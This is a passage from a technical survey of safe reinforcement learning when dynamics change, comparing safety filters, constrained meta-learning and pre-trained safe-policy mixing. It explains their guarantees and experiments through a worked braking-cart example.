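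The rule suits costs that build up gradually better than rare accidents. An overrun costs 1, so a limit of 0.05 on the actual cost would forbid every overrun, although the budget allows five. The cart could instead limit the predicted probability of an overrun, but that prediction is likely to be wrong just after the floor changes. *ProSh* (2025) takes a related approach, adding the remaining budget to the state and adjusting the probabilities of the policy's actions before drawing one. This keeps the cost within the budget on average.

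Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, adds forecasts in a system called LILAC+. For driving, its context consists of traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise. A simple model forecasts the context from how often each kind of change has occurred, with a bias towards no change. LILAC+ then applies three constraints, and an action must satisfy all of them:

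- Context-based constraints set the required gaps, closing speeds and times to collision for the current and forecast traffic.
- Adaptation-speed constraints become stricter when the context may change faster than the agent can adapt. LILAC+ divides the speed of the forecast change by the agent's estimated capacity and tightens the limits if this ratio, $\rho$, is above 1.
- Budget constraints divide the remaining budget over the remaining steps, then divide the result by $1+\alpha R+\beta\max(0,\rho-1)$, where $R$ is the forecast risk.

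With $\alpha=\beta=1$, a risk of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.5, the divisor is 2, so the cart's initial limit would fall from 0.05 to 0.025. The capacity estimate is crude because it is the size of the largest recent change from which the agent recovered without using the fallback, regardless of how long recovery took. One slow recovery from a large change could therefore make the ratio misleadingly low.

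### Driving experiments

In tests on four simulated driving tasks, each with four levels of change in traffic, adding the budget-based shield to a trained policy cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.69%. However, the shielded policy's collision rate, averaged over the tasks, rose from 0.15% in unchanging traffic to 1.0% under the strongest changes. In the merging task under the strongest changes, the shield lowered the rate only from 2.5% to 2.0%. The only baseline was the same policy without a shield, so the experiment does not show how much the budget rule contributes. A shield with a fixed limit might have prevented many of the same collisions.

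The LILAC+ experiment does include fixed constraints. On the merging task under strong changes, 30 runs over ten seeds gave these averages:

| Method | Steps in violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints removed 97% of the violations. Adapting them removed two thirds of the rest but reduced reward by 8%. These figures probably overstate what LILAC+ would achieve on a real road. Its context detector read the current traffic settings directly from the simulator, so the experiment tests how well the system uses a known context but hardly tests whether it can infer one.

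### Conditions behind the guarantees

An abrupt change breaks exchangeability, because errors from before the change no longer resemble the next one. Suppose someone spills water when the cart's 19 recorded errors all come from the grippy floor. The cart brakes 83 cm before the line and overruns it by 70 cm, and the prediction is off by 77 cm. If the cart keeps only its latest 19 errors, the 18th smallest is still an old one after the first overrun. The margin grows to 77 cm, just enough for the slippery floor, only after a second overrun.

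Kwon and colleagues use adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the margin based on recent errors to target a given miss rate over time. A long run of good predictions can still offset a cluster of misses just after a change. They also assume that the hidden parameters stay fixed within an episode. During the first 100 steps of the episode, they collect new errors without applying the conformal margin, so the robot lacks this protection when it has the least data on the new dynamics.

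Filters that rely on an inferred context need that context to be correct or to err on the side of caution. AL-Sunni and colleagues' guarantee requires a candidate model that does not overestimate safety, and a tolerance large enough to keep that model in use. They prove that such a tolerance exists if the candidates include a model of this kind, but the controller cannot determine how large it must be. Their hardware tests used zero tolerance, which relies on the best-fitting model being cautious enough.

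Coasting does not reveal the floor's friction, so the filter keeps a model for each candidate value, 0.6 and 0.3. It first intervenes 2.1 m before the line, which lets the cart stop safely on either floor. If the floor is grippy, the filter stays too cautious unless it probes the friction.

Even a perfect model does not help if no safe action is left. For example, if the friction drops to 0.3 when the cart is 1.2 m from the line, an overrun is already unavoidable. AL-Sunni and colleagues observed collisions with the rival adaptive filters only after moments when no action met the conditions. Their implementation then passed the original command through unfiltered, even though that command could be what caused the problem. Choosing the least unsafe option, as Adaptive Shielding does, or switching to a separate recovery policy seems a better default. The budget-based shield's guarantee assumes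 that an acceptable fallback always exists.

### Filters and the policies behind them

A common objection to filters is that they hide an unsafe policy. In one SafeDPA experiment, a filter kept a simulated pendulum within its safety limit under wind from every direction, even though the policy's actions were random.

The filter can even prevent the policy from learning to be safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) explains that the filter can replace many unsafe actions with the same safe one, so they all earn the same reward. For example, if the filter requires the cart to brake at 1.5 m/s², it changes proposals of 0 and 1 m/s² to 1.5, and the reward doesn't train the policy to choose the safer proposal.

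The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. For example, if the filter changes the action to 1.5 and the penalty is the square of the change, the penalty is 2.25 for a proposal of 0 but only 0.25 for a proposal of 1. In one set of tests by Markgraf and colleagues, such penalties clearly improved returns on two balancing tasks, slightly improved them on an energy-management task, and slightly lowered them on a navigation task, where the best safe route runs close to obstacles.

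A filter can prevent accidents while the policy learns, which is a strong argument for using one as long as it stays in place and its model is accurate. A change in dynamics can make the filter unreliable just when it is most needed. A penalty does not fully solve this problem, because a filter based on the old friction trains the policy to keep only the old stopping distance. If the cart has learned to coast until the filter intervenes, it will coast to 1.2 m from the line on the slippery floor and overrun. A policy that had learned to brake 2.3 m before the line would stop in time on either floor, even with the outdated filter.

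## Meta-learned policies that adapt by constrained gradient updates

A filter can keep an outdated policy from causing harm, but it doesn't update the policy. That requires changing the policy's weights, which usually takes a lot of experience. Meta-learning trains on many environments beforehand, with the aim that the policy can adapt in a few updates. Some meta-learning methods, such as that of Li and colleagues, adapt by updating a belief. Gradient-based methods keep changing the weights after deployment, so every update can make the policy safer or less safe.

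### Learning where to start

Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced the best-known version, model-agnostic meta-learning or MAML, in 2017. It has two nested loops. The inner loop copies the starting weights $\theta$, runs the policy in one training environment and takes one or more gradient steps there. The outer loop measures how well the adapted copies perform across environments and adjusts $\theta$ to make the next adaptation work better. With $\mathcal L_i$ as the loss in environment $i$ and $\alpha$ as the step size, Luo and colleagues write the objective as

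$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_i\Big[\mathcal L_i\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla\mathcal L_i(\theta)\big)\Big].$$

MAML measures the loss after the inner gradient step, so it favours weights that are easy to improve, even if they perform badly before that step. In a new environment, only the inner loop runs.

The cart shows why this is a problem when there is a budget. Suppose its policy has a single weight, the distance from the line at which full braking begins. The target is 0.8 m on the grippy floor and 1.6 m on the slippery one, each safe on its own floor. The loss is the squared distance from the target, and each inner step covers half of the remaining distance. The best starting point by MAML's objective is then 1.2 m, the average of the two targets. But the cart needs 1.53 m to stop on the slippery floor, so with this starting weight it overruns the line there by 33 cm.

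| Episode on the slippery floor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking point (m) | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Overruns in 100 stops | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The policy becomes safe after three updates, which is fast for reinforcement learning, but the cart overruns 300 times while collecting the data for those updates.

An average can even be unsafe in both environments. If a robot should pass an obstacle on the left in one wind and on the right in another, the average path leads into the obstacle.

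### Constrained updates in both loops

An obvious remedy is to constrain the inner loop. Cho and Sun (2023), in *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming*, did this with CPO, which looks for the largest predicted gain in reward within the budget. Starting from weights $\phi^k$, each inner update solves

$$\max_{\phi}\; g^\top(\phi-\phi^k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12\|\phi-\phi^k\|^2\le\delta,\qquad b+a^\top(\phi-\phi^k)\le 0,$$

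where $g$ and $a$ are the gradients of reward and cost, $b$ is the current cost minus the limit, and $\delta$ limits the size of the step. Their algorithm, Meta-CPO, takes five such updates in each training task.

The outer loop requires the derivative of the adapted weights with respect to the starting weights. This is routine to compute for an ordinary gradient step. A constrained update is harder to differentiate because its result is the solution of an optimisation problem. This problem is convex, so its solution satisfies a known set of equations, which can be differentiated to obtain the update's derivative. Multiplying the derivatives of all five updates gives the derivative for the whole adaptation. The outer loop then makes its own CPO update, with a constraint on cost. *Constrained Meta Agnostic Reinforcement* (2024) uses a first-order approximation to reduce computation, and allows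 various safe learning methods in the inner loop.

Cho and Sun describe their outer update as finding where the tasks' constraint sets intersect, but their formula averages the cost over tasks, so low costs in some tasks can offset a violation in another. The formula also uses costs measured after the policies adapt. If one constrained update brings the cart to 1.53 m on the slippery floor from any starting point between 1.2 and 1.53 m, all these starting points get the same score in the outer loop, even though most of them cause 100 overruns in the first episode.

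The theory extends CPO's argument that reward does not fall from one update to the next, and applies it to cost as well. It assumes that each update is small in KL divergence, which measures how much two policies' action probabilities differ. Because their optimisation software could not handle KL divergence efficiently, Cho and Sun limited the distance between the policies' weights instead. They acknowledge that this can undermine the guarantee, since a small change in weights can cause a large change in behaviour. The software also restricted them to small networks, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units.

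The Meta-CPO experiments used three simulated tasks, three random seeds, and test layouts outside the training range. In one task, a car drove in a circle past 7 to 12 hazards after training with 3 to 7, and the cost limit dropped from 10 to 5. Meta-CPO adapted to the tighter limit, while ordinary CPO and the two unconstrained methods were unstable or failed to meet it. The robots' physics did not change, so the experiments support adaptation to new layouts and limits but do not test adaptation to new dynamics.

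### Violations averaged over a sequence of tasks

Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-Online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that faces $T$ tasks one after another and uses each to improve its starting policy for the next. It repeats these steps:

1. Run a constrained algorithm called CRPO for $M$ steps from the current starting policy. CRPO increases reward while the cost is within the limit and reduces cost when it is not.
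2. Use the recorded data to estimate how often the resulting policy visits each state.
3. Move the starting policy closer to the resulting policy, especially in the states it visits often, and adjust the step size for the next task.

Khattar and colleagues bound two averages over tasks: the reward lost compared with the best feasible policy, and the constraint violation

$$\bar R_c=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb E\big[J_c(\hat\pi_t,p_t)\big]-d_t\Big),$$

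where $\hat\pi_t$ is the policy that CRPO returns for task $t$. In the simplest version, which assumes that the learner finds out the optimal policy after each task, both averages are at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T}+D^2}.$$

$D^2$ measures how different the tasks are, as the average KL divergence between their optimal policies and the single starting policy that best fits them all. A more practical version uses the learned policies instead of the optimal ones and adds a term for the estimation error. Experience with more tasks shrinks the first term under the root, but the bound never falls below $D/\sqrt M$. Once the bound is close to that level, halving it takes four times as many steps in every new environment.

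This average is signed, so low costs in some tasks can offset a large violation in another. Khattar and colleagues also give a bound for each task, but it grows with the divergence between that task's optimal policy and the starting policy. The divergence in a state is 0.69 if the starting policy gives the right action a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. The bound is therefore loosest for an unusual environment, such as the first slippery floor after many grippy ones.

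The bounds also cover only the policy returned after $M$ steps. CRPO starts lowering the cost only after it detects a violation, so violations during those steps are expected.

The starting policy is assumed to give every action at least some minimum probability in every state, because otherwise the divergence could be infinite. This assumption makes the starting policy itself less safe. Suppose the cart chooses an action every 0.1 seconds and has a 1% chance of coasting each time. A full stop on the slippery floor takes about ten choices, so the cart coasts at least once in about 10% of its stops. If it started braking at the last possible moment, it would overrun in each of those stops. *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* (2025) aims for safety throughout the sequence of tasks. It treats choosing the next starting weights as a separate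 reinforcement-learning problem, in which the tasks are the states and the starting weights are the actions.

### A closed-form update from a safe start

Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, address the adaptation period more directly. They train a starting policy to satisfy the constraint in every task, and then adapt it by a formula that keeps it safe. For a single constraint, the formula is

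$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{start}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{A_r(s,a)-u\,A_c(s,a)}{\eta}\Big).$$

$A_r$ and $A_c$ are the advantages of an action in reward and cost under the starting policy. The multiplier $u$ sets how heavily cost counts against reward, and a larger $\eta$ makes the change to the policy smaller. Suppose the cart is equally likely to brake or coast. Coasting has an advantage of 1 in both reward and cost, and braking has −1 in both. With $u=3$ and $\eta=2$, the exponent is −1 for coasting and 1 for braking, so the probability of braking rises from 0.5 to 0.88. The algorithm finds $u$ by solving a small optimisation problem, and needs no gradient steps to compute the new policy.

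Xu and Zhu prove that if the starting policy is safe in the new environment and the step-size parameter is suitable, the updated policy is also safe and earns at least as much reward. Each updated policy can then be the safe starting point for the next update, a property they call anytime safety. Collecting data for the first update is also safe, at least in terms of expected cost, because it uses the safe starting policy. In the cart example, a policy that brakes 1.6 m before the line would be a safe starting policy on both floors, but MAML's policy, which brakes at 1.2 m, would not.

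The designer can choose how strictly the starting policy must satisfy the constraint. Under the strict setting, every adapted policy is safe, but the theorem compares its reward only with that of a policy that stays below the budget by a margin $\epsilon$. Under the loosest setting, the theorem compares its reward with that of the best feasible policy, but the cost may exceed the budget by up to $\epsilon$. The value of $\epsilon$ depends on the task distribution and includes the factor $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 39,600 at $\gamma=0.99$. Unless the other factors are tiny, the loosest setting permits very large violations, and the strict setting guarantees little about reward if no policy can achieve such a large margin.

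Ni and Kamgarpour state that the guarantee assumes the test task is known. Xu and Zhu instead call the test task new in their conference presentation and refer to unseen tasks in the abstract of *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. However, the formula uses the advantages in the new environment, and calculating these exactly would require knowing the dynamics. The theorem in the presentation has no term for errors in estimating the advantages. Ni and Kamgarpour's description therefore fits the theorem, although in the intended use, on an unseen task, the controller has to estimate the advantages from experience.

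The difference matters most when data are scarce. A starting policy that overruns 4% of its stops is within the cart's budget of 5 per 100, but it has a 66% chance of no overruns in its first ten stops. The controller could then estimate that braking later causes no overruns, and the next policy could exceed the budget.

Xu and Zhu tested their method on six simulated tasks against Meta-CPO, MAML with a cost penalty, and a meta-learned version of CRPO. They plotted the highest cost across test tasks at each adaptation step, because an average could hide an unsafe task. They report strict compliance with the constraints, up to 70% faster training and up to 50% faster testing.

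Ni and Kamgarpour ran a separate test with changed dynamics. An agent crosses a 7 × 7 grid while limiting its time in unsafe cells, and the environments differ only in how often its moves go astray. Xu and Zhu's method stayed within the limit in all ten test environments. However, Ni and Kamgarpour started every method from a policy that was trained for the noisiest environment and was safe in all the others, so the test satisfied the theorem's main condition by design. Their own method, which gradually mixes a safe policy with a more rewarding one, had about half the regret of the best competing method.

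### Adapting a risk estimate

When the dynamics change, the states that violate the constraint often stay the same, but different behaviour leads to them. For this reason, Luo and colleagues' MESA applies meta-learning to its risk network instead of to the policy. It trains the network to satisfy

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)=c+\gamma_{\text{risk}}(1-c)\,\mathbb E\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big],$$

where $c$ is 1 if the state violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. MESA applies MAML to this network on the recorded training data, then takes 100 to 500 gradient steps on the small dataset from the changed environment. It also trains a recovery policy to choose low-risk actions. While a task policy learns online, an existing method called Recovery RL switches to the recovery policy whenever the estimated risk is above a threshold.

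The training data contain many violations, so the network tends to overestimate risk at first. Luo and colleagues consider this useful because it makes the robot cautious until the network has learned from the task policy's behaviour. However, the estimate covers only a short horizon. With their usual settings, a discount of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.1, a violation that is certain to happen in ten steps has an estimated risk of 0.107, which triggers the recovery policy. At eleven steps, the risk is 0.086 and the task policy keeps control. A heavy robot that takes longer to stop would need a higher discount or a lower threshold. MESA has no formal safety guarantee.

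Unlike Cho and Sun's experiments, the MESA experiments changed the physics. The tests included a pole longer than any in training, and a simulated cheetah and ant that each lost power in one joint. Over five seeds, MESA reduced violations by up to half while performing about as well on the task. The gain was largest for the cheetah and the ant. In two navigation tasks, MESA was only slightly better than a network trained on the pooled data without meta-learning, probably because safe behaviour varied little between those environments. MESA also adapted better than that network when the cheetah's joints lost only part of their power, although MESA had trained only on complete failures.

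The violation counts leave out the adaptation dataset, which Luo and colleagues collected by running a random policy in the changed environment:

| Robot | Steps in the adaptation dataset | Violations in it |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 1,000 | 200 |
| Cheetah | 40,000 | 2,400 |
| Ant | 40,000 | 11,200 |

Episodes continued after a violation during this collection, so a single fall could add many violations. A smaller dataset would reduce the number. MESA worked nearly as well with a quarter of the cheetah's data, about ten episodes, but did worse with an eighth. At the same rate, even the quarter would contain about 600 violations. Accident logs could supply such data without new accidents only if someone had already recorded them under the same fault.

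### Poor results in later comparisons

Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, later compared two gradient-based methods, MAML with a cost penalty and Xu and Zhu's method, with a network that adapts from its history while its weights stay fixed. Neither gradient-based method adapted safely and performed well within the available episodes. Moeini and colleagues argue that such methods use past episodes only to adjust the weights, and so lose the details of what happened.

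This is a weakness when experience is scarce. A robot that remembers where it hit an obstacle can avoid that spot in the next episode, but a gradient update has to estimate how thousands of weights should change from a batch of noisy episodes, and a small batch makes the estimate unreliable. Reusing experience can reduce how much is needed. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Universal Policy Adaptation* (Xu and Zhu, 2024) takes several optimisation steps on data collected once, but its method has no safety constraint.

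The tests may also have disadvantaged the gradient-based methods. Two of the three benchmarks move the goal and obstacles to arrangements outside the training distribution. Xu and Zhu's guarantee requires a starting policy that is safe in the new task, and training can ensure this only for tasks like those it covered. If obstacles can appear anywhere, the only policy that is safe everywhere may be to stand still, which earns no reward and reveals little about the environment. The poor result for MAML with a penalty is less surprising, since that method has no safety guarantee and a fixed penalty weight is hard to set well even for a single task.

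Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) later repeated the comparison in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, giving Xu and Zhu's method a network that summarises its history. This addresses part of the objection, but the two studies share several authors, so the second is not an independent replication.

In the grid experiment, Xu and Zhu's method started from a policy that was safe in every environment, and it remained safe. This suggests that an unsuitable starting policy caused at least some of the violations in the other tests. The method still earned reward more slowly than Ni and Kamgarpour's did from the same policy, so the slow learning probably comes from the method itself. However, the grid has only 49 cells, and a robot with many joints would need far more data to estimate the advantages on which safe updates depend.

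## Starting from a policy that is safe in every expected environment

A controller can choose among policies that the designer prepared in simulation instead of working out a new one from scarce data. It can rely on a policy that is safe in all the simulated environments while it learns which of the others it can safely use. Ni and Kamgarpour published such a method in January 2026. They proved that, with high probability, every policy it runs satisfies the constraints. They also proved that no other method would need much less data in the worst case.

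The sign convention here is the reverse of the one used so far. Each step has a constraint signal between −1 and 1, and a policy's constraint value is the expected discounted sum of these signals. This value corresponds to the budget minus the expected cost, and with $\gamma=0.9$ it lies between −10 and 10. A policy is feasible if its constraint value is at least zero, and has a safety margin of $\xi$ if the value is at least $\xi$.

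### Preparing the policies in simulation

The method extends an algorithm that Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, designed for problems without constraints. Training takes place entirely in simulation:

1. Sample many environments from the distribution the designer expects. Two of them count as neighbours if their rewards, constraint signals, starting states and transition probabilities all differ by at most $\varepsilon$.
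2. Pick the environment with the most neighbours, set those neighbours aside, and repeat until only a small fraction of the sample remains. The environments picked form the cover. If the sample is too small for its cover to be reliable, double it and start again.
3. Learn a near-optimal policy, called a candidate here, for each environment in the cover.
4. Learn one safe policy with a margin of $\xi$ in every environment in the cover, for example by repeatedly improving it in whichever environment it violates the constraint most.
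5. Store each candidate with its predicted reward and constraint value in its own environment, and with the same predictions for the safe policy there.

### Raising a candidate's share

In the new environment, the controller selects the candidate policy with the highest predicted reward. Running this candidate in every episode could violate the constraint, so the controller mixes it with the safe policy. At the start of each episode, it chooses the candidate with probability $\alpha$ and the safe policy otherwise, then follows the chosen policy until the episode ends.

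The share starts at 0, so at first only the safe policy runs, but its stopping times can already rule out candidates. A full stop from 3 m/s takes the cart 0.5 seconds on the grippy floor and 1 second on the slippery one. If the safe policy's stops take twice as long as the grippy-floor entry predicts, the controller can discard the grippy-floor candidate without running it.

After each episode, the controller compares the average reward and constraint value since the last change of share with the predictions. After $n$ episodes out of a planned total of $K$, it allows a difference of

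$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4K/\delta)}{n(1-\gamma)^2}}+\varepsilon(L+1),\qquad L=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The first term accounts for chance, and $\delta$ limits the probability that chance alone makes the test give a wrong result. The second term accounts for the gap between the new environment and the nearest one in the cover. If either average falls outside the allowed range, the controller discards the candidate and starts the next one at a share of 0. If both averages stay within the range for long enough, the controller raises the candidate's share.

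When $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the first share is

$$\alpha_1=\frac{v}{v+2/(1-\gamma)},$$

where $v$ is the safe policy's predicted margin. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $v=2$, this is 2/(2+20), or about 0.09. Even if the candidate has the worst possible constraint value, −10, the mixture's value is 0.91 × 2 − 0.09 × 10, or about 0.9, so it remains feasible. The formula leaves this room because the first stage only confirms that the safe policy's true margin is at least half the predicted one. If the true margin is 1, the worst candidate brings the mixture to exactly 0.

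Later increases rely on the mixture's constraint value being linear in the share. In the example, the tests show that the value is at most 3 at a share of 0 and at least 0.91 at a share of 0.09. The steepest line consistent with these bounds reaches zero at a share of 0.13, which becomes the next share. Each further increase multiplies the odds of choosing the candidate by 1.5.

A stage lasts $32\ln(4K/\delta)/\big((1-\gamma)^2v_m^2\big)$ episodes, where $v_m$ is the predicted constraint value of the current mixture. The table assumes 10 million planned episodes, $\delta=0.001$, and a candidate that should just meet the constraint.

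| Increases so far | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's share | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Episodes needed | 20,000 | 98,000 | 240,000 | 720,000 | 3.9 million |

The last increases are slow because the mixture's margin shrinks along with the safe policy's share, and a smaller margin takes more data to confirm. Constants in proofs like this are usually pessimistic, but a real robot could not run for millions of episodes just to switch policies.

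### The guarantee

The central quantity in the theory is the covering number $\mathcal C_\varepsilon$, the smallest number of environments whose neighbourhoods of radius $\varepsilon$ contain at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the distribution. The theorem requires $(8L+18)\,\varepsilon\le\xi$. It then states that, with probability at least $1-26\delta-9\delta\ln\mathcal C_\varepsilon$, every policy run in the new environment is feasible and the total reward lost over $K$ episodes is at most of order

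$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathcal C_\varepsilon K}}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\xi}+\frac{\varepsilon K}{\xi(1-\gamma)^3},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term covers the search for a good candidate, and its average per episode shrinks over time. The second does not shrink, because even the right candidate is only near-optimal.

The theorem holds with a lower probability than it appears to. With a covering number of 10 and $\delta=0.01$, that probability is only 0.53. Raising it to 0.95 requires $\delta=0.001$, and the training algorithm then starts by sampling about 48 million environments.

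To find a feasible policy within $\varepsilon_r$ of the best reward, the method needs a number of steps in the new environment of order

$$\frac{\mathcal C_{\xi\varepsilon_r(1-\gamma)^3}}{\xi^2\,\varepsilon_r^2\,(1-\gamma)^5}.$$

The numbers of states $S$ and actions $A$ do not appear in this bound. The best model-based method that explores safely without prior training needs on the order of $S^2A/\big(\xi^2\varepsilon_r^2(1-\gamma)^6\big)$ steps. On a grid with 49 cells and four actions, training therefore saves data if fewer than about 96,000 environments cover the distribution. The comparison is less favourable to training if the learner may violate the constraint while it learns. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives a bound for that case that grows only with $SA$, and compared with that bound, training saves data only if fewer than about 200 environments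 cover the distribution.

This benefit also matters less over time. Ye and colleagues prove that for some families of environments, even knowing the exact distribution cannot reduce long-run loss of reward by more than a factor of 16. With enough episodes, the controller learns what it needs from the environment.

### The margin and the lower bound

The Slater condition requires at least one policy to satisfy the constraint by a positive margin. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, analyzed how this margin affects the number of samples needed to learn in a single simulated environment. If the final policy may violate the constraint slightly, learning takes about as many samples as it would without a constraint. Requiring zero violation multiplies that number by $1/\big((1-\gamma)^2\xi^2\big)$, where $\xi$ is the largest margin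 any policy can achieve. At $\gamma=0.9$, the factor is 25 for a margin of 2 and 2,500 for a margin of 0.2.

Because estimates contain errors, the learner has to aim for a constraint value somewhat above zero, say $\Delta$. It can do this by mixing in the safest policy with weight $\Delta/\xi$, which loses at most $\Delta/\big(\xi(1-\gamma)\big)$ in reward. If the safety margin $\xi$ is small, $\Delta$ must be tiny to keep this loss low, and estimating the constraint value that precisely takes a lot of data. With no margin, zero violation may be unachievable, as *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) proves for learning from recorded data.

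Ni and Kamgarpour adapt the hard cases of Vaswani and colleagues to many environments. They construct a distribution for which any algorithm needs at least

$$\tilde\Omega\left(\frac{\mathcal C_{\xi\varepsilon_r(1-\gamma)^3}}{\xi^2\,\varepsilon_r^2\,(1-\gamma)^5}\right)$$

samples, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. This matches the upper bound. The environments differ in single transition probabilities at the ends of different branches of a tree, so data from one branch reveal nothing about the others.

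The lower bound applies even to an algorithm that can sample any state directly and violate the constraint freely while it learns. So in the worst case, most of the extra data is needed to make the final policy strictly feasible, and staying safe during learning adds little.

However, most robotics problems do not resemble this worst case. The construction has about six states per environment, so the number of states grows with the covering number and training offers little advantage over learning from scratch. A robot that can distinguish two floors by braking hard once needs far less data. Ni and Kamgarpour suggest using such structure in future work.

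### How fine the cover has to be

At $\gamma=0.9$, $L$ is 190 and $8L+18$ is 1,538. With a margin of 2, the theorem requires $\varepsilon\le 2/1{,}538$, or about 0.0013. All but a small fraction of possible environments must have a counterpart in the cover whose transition probabilities differ from theirs by at most 0.13 percentage points.

Even this accuracy mainly ensures safety. The share cannot exceed $1-(4L+9)\varepsilon/v$, which is 0.5 here, and the best candidate is only guaranteed to come within 5.9 of the optimal reward, out of a possible 10. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.5 requires $\varepsilon$ to be about 0.00011.

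Suppose one hidden parameter varies uniformly from 0 to 1, and the distance between two environments is the difference in that parameter. With $\varepsilon=0.0013$, each environment covers an interval of 0.0026, so about 385 environments are enough to cover the range. Two such parameters require about 148,000 environments, and three require 57 million. Each environment needs its own trained policy. A distribution concentrated on a small region requires far fewer environments.

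Some systems have no finite cover. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that the covering number is finite if the environment changes continuously with its parameters, but they measure distance using total variation. If the cart moves without randomness, this distance is 1 between any two different friction values, so each environment covers only itself.

### The gridworld experiment

The experiment uses the 7 × 7 grid on which Xu and Zhu's method also remained safe. The agent earns 10 per step once it reaches the goal, and entering an unsafe cell in the third or fifth column incurs a cost of 10. The expected discounted cost must not exceed 1.5, with $\gamma=0.9$. Tasks differed only in their noise, the probability that a random move replaces the chosen one, so the experiment directly tests changed dynamics. Noise was drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0.3 and cut off at 0 and 0.5. At low noise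 the best route goes up the fourth column between the unsafe cells, and at higher noise it follows the edge of the grid.

The other two baselines, which explore safely without a training phase, also remained feasible. The new method had about half the regret of the best baseline. Since every method started from the same safe policy, this advantage came mainly from the new method's set of ready-made candidates.

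Preparation is unusually easy on the grid. Any policy that is feasible at a noise level of 0.5 is also feasible at all lower levels, so one calculation for the noisiest case provides the safe policy, and a linear program gives the optimal policy for each level. Once the costs are rescaled to the range used in the theory, the margin can be at most 0.15, so the theorem would require an accuracy of about 0.0001. Covering the range of noise would take about 1,900 environments. That is practical for a small grid, but much less so for a robot that needs a separately trained neural network for each environment.

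### One policy for every environment

The theorem assumes a simultaneous Slater condition, under which a single policy satisfies the constraints with a margin of $\xi$ in every environment. *Natural Policy Gradient and Actor Critic Methods for Constrained Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar assumption across tasks. For a single environment, the ordinary Slater condition is mild. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) points out that designers usually know a policy that satisfies the constraint with a margin. If some policy is feasible, loosening the limit slightly creates a margin, as *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) notes.

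These replies do not carry over to many environments. Suppose a robot crosses a narrow bridge in a wind from either the left or the right, and has one steering policy for each wind. The matching policy has a constraint value of 5 and the wrong one has −10. Each wind alone allows a margin of 5. An equal mixture of the two policies has a value of −2.5 in both winds, and any other mixture does worse in one of them. The designer would have to loosen the limit by more than 2.5 to create any margin.

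A better reply is to give the robot a wider choice of policies. It could refuse to cross, which is safe in any wind, and the mixture would then gradually introduce the steering policies. It could also sense the wind before stepping onto the bridge and steer accordingly, which counts as a single policy if the robot's state includes recent observations.

### Environments outside the training distribution

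Suppose training covers frictions from 0.3 to 0.6 and the safe policy brakes 1.6 m before the line. On ice with a friction of 0.1, the cart needs 4.6 m to stop, so it overruns the line every time, even while the candidate's share is still 0. The controller discards one candidate after another and each time returns to the same policy, which is unsafe on this ice.

An empty list of candidates would clearly signal a problem, but too late. The margin protects against small departures. A policy's constraint value changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two environments, so a margin of 2 covers a distance of about 0.01. Widening the training distribution protects against larger departures, but it requires a larger cover and usually reduces the common margin. Ni and Kamgarpour leave distribution shift to future work.

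The cover may also leave out a small fraction of the rare environments within the distribution. However small that fraction is, a robot deployed in one of those environments may have no safety guarantee for as long as it stays there.

### A change during testing

The proof also assumes that the new environment stays fixed. Suppose someone spills water after the grippy-floor candidate has reached a share of 0.9. The cart then overruns at all 100 stops in nine episodes out of ten.

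The test will eventually discard the candidate, but it averages over all the episodes since the last increase in share. If the spill lowers the mixture's constraint value by 5 and $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the number of further episodes needed to trigger the test depends on how much old data there is:

| Episodes in the average before the spill | Further episodes until the candidate is discarded |
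|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 1,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 14,000 |

If the controller receives a signal that the floor has changed, it can return to the safe policy at once and restore all the candidates, including any it discarded on the old floor. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) handles constraints that change during learning by requiring one policy to satisfy them with a margin in every round. The safe policy meets a similar requirement as long as each new floor is close to one in the cover. Without a signal, the controller could restart at regular intervals, but it would run the safe policy for about 20,000 episodes each time, based on the table above.

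### Safety on average over a random choice

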